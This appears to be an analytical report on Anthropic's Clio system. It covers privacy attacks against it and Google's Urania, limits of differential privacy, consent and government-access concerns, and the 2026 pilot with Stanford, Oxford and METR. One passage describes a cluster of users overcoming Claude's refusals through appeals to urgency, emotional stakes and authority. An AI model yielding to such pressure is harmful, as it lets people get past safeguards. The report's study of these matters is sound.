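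Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania, giving it the list of diseases as its keywords to make the test as hard as possible. With Claude models, 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. With Qwen, the figures were 51% and 100%. These settings offer almost no formal protection, because at ε = 25 one conversation could make a result 72 billion times as likely. The noise disrupted this attack, but the guarantee did not rule out a better one. Peter Kairouz, one of the attack's three authors, also helped develop Urania, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

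Google has since used Urania with a much stronger guarantee. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini assistant. The results, published in November, had a total ε of at most 0.04 and still included about 800 clusters, such as restaurant menus and floor plans. Large datasets make this easier because the same noise distorts a big count less than a small one.

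Random sampling can also strengthen the guarantee, because most conversations never enter the analysis. A system with ε = 3.7 that runs on one conversation in 1,000 has an ε of about 0.04 for the whole population. Anthropic also relies on sampling in its case against planting, but Clio has no underlying guarantee for sampling to strengthen.

In the Google study, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's classifications against the original conversations, a problem that also arises when Clio is used for research. Their guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person, so the combined limit for someone with 20 conversations in the data could be as loose as ε = 0.8.

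Newer systems lose less information. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaced clustering with noisy counts of keywords, which a model uses to propose topics. It outperformed Urania, especially under strict privacy settings. If too few keywords remain after the noise is added, however, the model fills the gaps from its training, and the resulting categories may be sensible without reflecting what people actually discussed.

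In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead built categories around questions that analysts supply in advance. At ε = 1 on WildChat, their system's output gave correct answers to 63% of factual questions, compared with 6% for Urania's. They designed SHIP for this task and did not test whether it could reveal unexpected patterns. It could suit a study that tracks known uses of Claude, but no test has yet shown that it could replace Clio for finding unknown ones.

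### Problems that better filters would not solve

A finding can harm a group without identifying any of its members. Suppose a study reported that people who write to Claude in a particular minority language often ask about avoiding deportation. Officials could use this to justify closer scrutiny of everyone who speaks the language, including people who have never used Claude. Differential privacy would not prevent this harm, because it is designed to hide individuals while preserving facts about populations.

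Tamkin and colleagues list group privacy among Clio's remaining risks. Anthropic's 2026 threat model covers small, identifiable groups, such as one religious congregation, but excludes conclusions about large anonymous populations. Anthropic leaves wider concerns about groups to be addressed when each study is designed and approved. That is reasonable, but Anthropic and its research partners make the decision, and the people under study have no formal part in it.

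Anthropic does not ask users for consent before each Clio study, because its privacy policy already permits it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. Its help page describes Clio's safeguards but mentions no way to opt out. Some people may object to a model reading their conversations for research at all, however little Anthropic publishes. Tamkin and colleagues recognised that users might find Clio invasive, and their main answer was to be open about it. Openness helps users decide whether to keep using Claude, but it doesn't give them a way to keep their conversations out of Clio.

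Governments could also demand data. Clio's research safeguards limit what appears in its results, but Anthropic still holds the conversations behind them. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, authorised staff can link results to accounts. A system that finds everyone discussing a subject, for a fraction of a cent per conversation, could make a broad demand much easier to fulfil. Civil-society experts raised government access with Anthropic while it was developing Clio. The paper says that such feedback shaped the system, but describes no specific protection against legal demands. Clio's general safeguards against misuse are access controls, limits on how long Anthropic keeps data, and collecting only the data Clio needs.

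Anthropic can also change its policies. In 2024 it said it did not train its models on users' conversations by default. In 2025 it changed its consumer terms and began asking users to choose whether to allow such training. Training is separate from Clio, but the change affects what people agree to when they use Claude.

The 2024 paper also listed, among its protections against misuse, that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography". By October 2026, Anthropic was using Clio to report what share of US conversations concerned the midterm elections. A national total reveals very little about any one person, but the limit, which Anthropic had offered as a safeguard for civil liberties, no longer held.

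## What can outside researchers do with Clio?

Anthropic chooses which analyses to run with Clio and which results to publish. Before 2026, outside researchers studying how people use Claude could read the company's reports or use public datasets of chatbot conversations. Anthropic says neither is enough for independent research.

### Company reports and public datasets

Company reports draw on real usage, but the company picks the questions and the categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how studies sponsored by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sorted conversations by type of work. All three used O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic's study matched about a million conversations to specific tasks. The other two used a broader level of the catalogue, and OpenAI's then combined its results into even broader groups. If the reports suggest that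 people use Claude and ChatGPT differently, some of the difference may come from how the studies sorted the conversations.

Outsiders also cannot check such reports. Guo (2026), in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Public datasets let researchers read the conversations, but *ShareChat* (2025) points out that users typically agreed to share their chats in exchange for access to the service, so they knew that others might read them. The mix of requests can also be unusual. WildChat contains many image prompts, and Tamkin and colleagues found many attempts to test the models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website where visitors try out different models. Researchers would probably overestimate how much people use AI for art if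 they relied on WildChat, and how often people try to break its rules if they relied on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven datasets that researchers collected with users' consent. It covers 24,521 conversations with 52 models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Researchers can use it to compare companies, which they can't do with Clio. But the pool is only about a tenth the size of a single study in Anthropic's pilot, and its conversations date from 2023 to 2025.

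### How the 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic started the pilot in February 2026 with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group submitted a proposal and a list of facets. Anthropic's staff helped the groups put their questions into a form Clio could run.

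Anthropic then ran the questions on WildChat, where the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. The groups could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them. Anthropic then paid for each group to get a full run on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

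The researchers received the clusters, with their descriptions and sizes, and tables showing how pairs of facets overlapped, but they never saw any of these conversations. Stanford's group could see, for example, that conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for the highest-stakes tasks. But because each table covered only two facets, they could not compare high-stakes and trivial tasks within a single subject, such as law. High stakes may lead people to talk to Claude for longer, or legal questions may take more turns. The groups also could not follow users over time, so a study of learning could not test what users remembered a month later.

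Anthropic's staff read every cluster before sharing the results. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described rule-breaking, and edited or removed only those that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

| Group | Data | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
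| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Stanford's account differs slightly. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. On Anthropic's account, most of the misuse is still in the released data, so the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the data to study misuse. One cluster that Stanford published supports Anthropic's account. It describes users who tried to overcome Claude's refusals by appealing to urgency, emotional stakes and authority.

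The Oxford figures leave out one facet, which Anthropic withheld entirely because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results and share a first draft. Anthropic checked the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to their descriptions of Clio. Anthropic has since released the same outputs to the public.

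### Why wording errors were hard to catch

Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations, because Anthropic would have had to review every new batch of results for privacy before sharing it. They used WildChat, a public dataset, instead. Public datasets are a poor guide to how people use Claude, and some questions that worked well on WildChat's casual and creative chats produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

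One question might be whether the user accepted Claude's work. A user who wants a prompt for an image generator may try it at once and come back to complain, while one who wants a contract clause may copy it and leave. A question that gets sensible answers about the first conversation could easily get wrong answers about the second, and nobody would be able to open the transcript and notice the error.

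Stanford's trial could establish little because its checks were limited. For each facet, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team revised the prompts until they all matched. Because the team used the same ten conversations throughout, perfect agreement is weak evidence of how well the prompts would work on new ones. Even if Claude labelled ten new conversations correctly, its true accuracy could still be about 74%. The team also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but mainly to check that the answers were spread across the categories, which doesn't show whether they were correct.

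All this checking made the pilot slow. Staff had to help design each study, review it for legal and privacy risks, read all the clusters and read the drafts. Anthropic published its first account six months after the partnerships began, and Stanford's paper followed in November. Anthropic says the programme is hard to expand because the work is resource-intensive.

### What Stanford found

Stanford's best-known result is that people bring Claude more important work than earlier research suggested. Claude sorted the task in each conversation into one of four levels, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. Of the tasks it could rate, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of its conversations rated high-stakes.

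The top two levels make up 56% of the conversations that had a task to rate, but about 37% of all conversations, because 34% had no task to rate. Anthropic therefore overstated the result when it summarised it as over half of Claude conversations involving people "delegating consequential tasks to AI".

The threshold for "consequential" is also lower than the word may suggest, as the prompt's examples include an email to a client that needs careful wording and onboarding documents for new employees. Claude rated the task the conversation was about, whether or not the user had handed it over. Someone who asked what a clause in their lease meant, and then negotiated the lease alone, could count as having delegated a consequential task.

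Claude also answered a separate question about whether each conversation involved a high-stakes task. It said yes for 7.8% of them, almost exactly the share that the four-level scale implies for all conversations. This gives the numbers some support, because it shows that Claude applied the idea consistently. It is unknown whether a lawyer or an accountant would set the same threshold for high stakes.

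Stanford also found that the user led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. Claude worked mostly alone in 18%, and this was most common when people wanted a finished document, such as a slide presentation (59%). These figures cover only the chat app, where a person usually has to type something before Claude continues. Shao and colleagues had no data from Claude Code or Claude Cowork, which can do much more on their own, so the results may not apply to the use that most concerns people worried about losing oversight of AI.

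About half of conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, from a vague request to a false answer. Claude attributed 39% of these cases to the model, 19% to the user and 42% to both. The researchers could not test whether Claude fairly judged its own mistakes against the user's.

When users ran into friction, challenging the model's reasoning seemed to work better than rewording the same request. Claude rated the friction as productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the effort people put into working through friction "leads to better results", but the study shows only that people often recovered. It did not compare the quality of their finished work with work from conversations that went smoothly.

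### Early results from Oxford and METR

The other two groups' results are preliminary. Anthropic summarised them in August 2026 and said full write-ups would follow, but neither appears to have come out by early December.

Oxford's group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Eccentric behaviour by Claude was associated with more intellectual engagement. The group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

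These links do not show that Claude's behaviour caused the feelings. A friendly user may draw a friendly reply, and an aggressive request may lead to both a refusal and an argument. The measurement is also a problem because Claude judged both sides of each conversation. If a cheerful exchange made it rate everyone more generously, warmth and happiness would appear together even if the user was only being polite. Clio's published accuracy figures cover only topics, so they can't be used to check these ratings or Stanford's findings about friction and about who led the work.

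METR wants to know how much time coding agents save. Claude estimates how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR compares this with how long it actually took. If the estimate is three hours and the user finished in one, the time savings factor is three. Anthropic drew the sample from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare usage before and after. Early results suggest newer models save users significantly more time than older ones.

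METR had tried the method on its own staff first. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven employees and found time-savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. Its author called this a soft upper bound and believed that the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One likely reason is that people ask an agent for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. For example, if an agent helps someone make a chart in one hour instead of five, they have not saved four hours unless the chart was needed.

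In the pilot, METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. This is a weak test of the size of the savings, because if Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same but the time savings factor would double. A comparison between two models is more reliable, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. It could still be inaccurate if people gave the new model different kinds of work.

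METR's study may matter most for AI safety, because the group plans to look at how much AI speeds up research. If AI systems take over more of their own development, outsiders will want an estimate of the pace from someone other than the developers.

### How independent were the researchers?

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the research's accuracy. Otherwise the groups were free to publish, even if the results were inconvenient for Anthropic. Accuracy is the broadest ground, because a company could call almost any unwelcome finding inaccurate. Anthropic says the corrections it asked for concerned descriptions of Clio's method. Stanford's paper does include results that a company might not advertise. For example, hallucination caused the friction in 8.3% of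 the conversations that had any, or about 4% of all conversations.

The released data adds a further check because anyone, including people Anthropic would never have chosen as partners, can use it to recalculate a percentage or argue for a different interpretation of a cluster.

But the company kept a great deal of control. It selected three groups that it already knew and trusted, partly because a pilot was bound to have problems. That was a sensible way to start, but nobody has yet tested how the programme would treat a hostile critic. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, also had the final say on what data to share. Anthropic's explanation for withholding the Oxford facet is plausible, since a bad question can easily produce misleading clusters, but people outside the project cannot tell whether the results were faulty or just unwelcome.

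The pilot also left out Team and Enterprise accounts and developers who use Claude through its API. The studies, which are largely about work, therefore don't include people who use Claude through their employer's account.

Most important, the researchers could not check any cluster against its conversations. They could choose their questions and reach their own conclusions, but Anthropic drew the samples and the answers were generated by Claude, its model. If Claude consistently misjudges something, Anthropic's studies and the outside ones will probably contain the same error, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between studies that used separate sources of data.

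### Access at other companies

Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI opened a similar programme to applicants in June 2026, when Anthropic's pilot was already under way. Under OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals*, each selected project receives $25,000, another $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement.

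OpenAI's programme could allow more detailed work. The visiting researcher or their assistant does the analysis, whereas Anthropic ran every query for its partners. On the application form for OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange*, researchers can request data from ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its coding agent, Codex. They also state how detailed the data must be and whether the project would link it to outside sources. However, the programme is aimed at economists, and a non-disclosure agreement could make it harder for others to check the results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announced publicly downloadable figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, but OpenAI chose the categories.

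*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, used individual conversations instead of clusters. The conversations came from up to 250 users per country and had identifying details removed. The researchers set aside 1,346 of them to develop and validate their classifier, so they could test it on the same service they were studying. Anthropic's partners had only WildChat for that purpose. But the privacy of Microsoft's users depended on the removal of identifying details, without the added protection of combining conversations into large groups.
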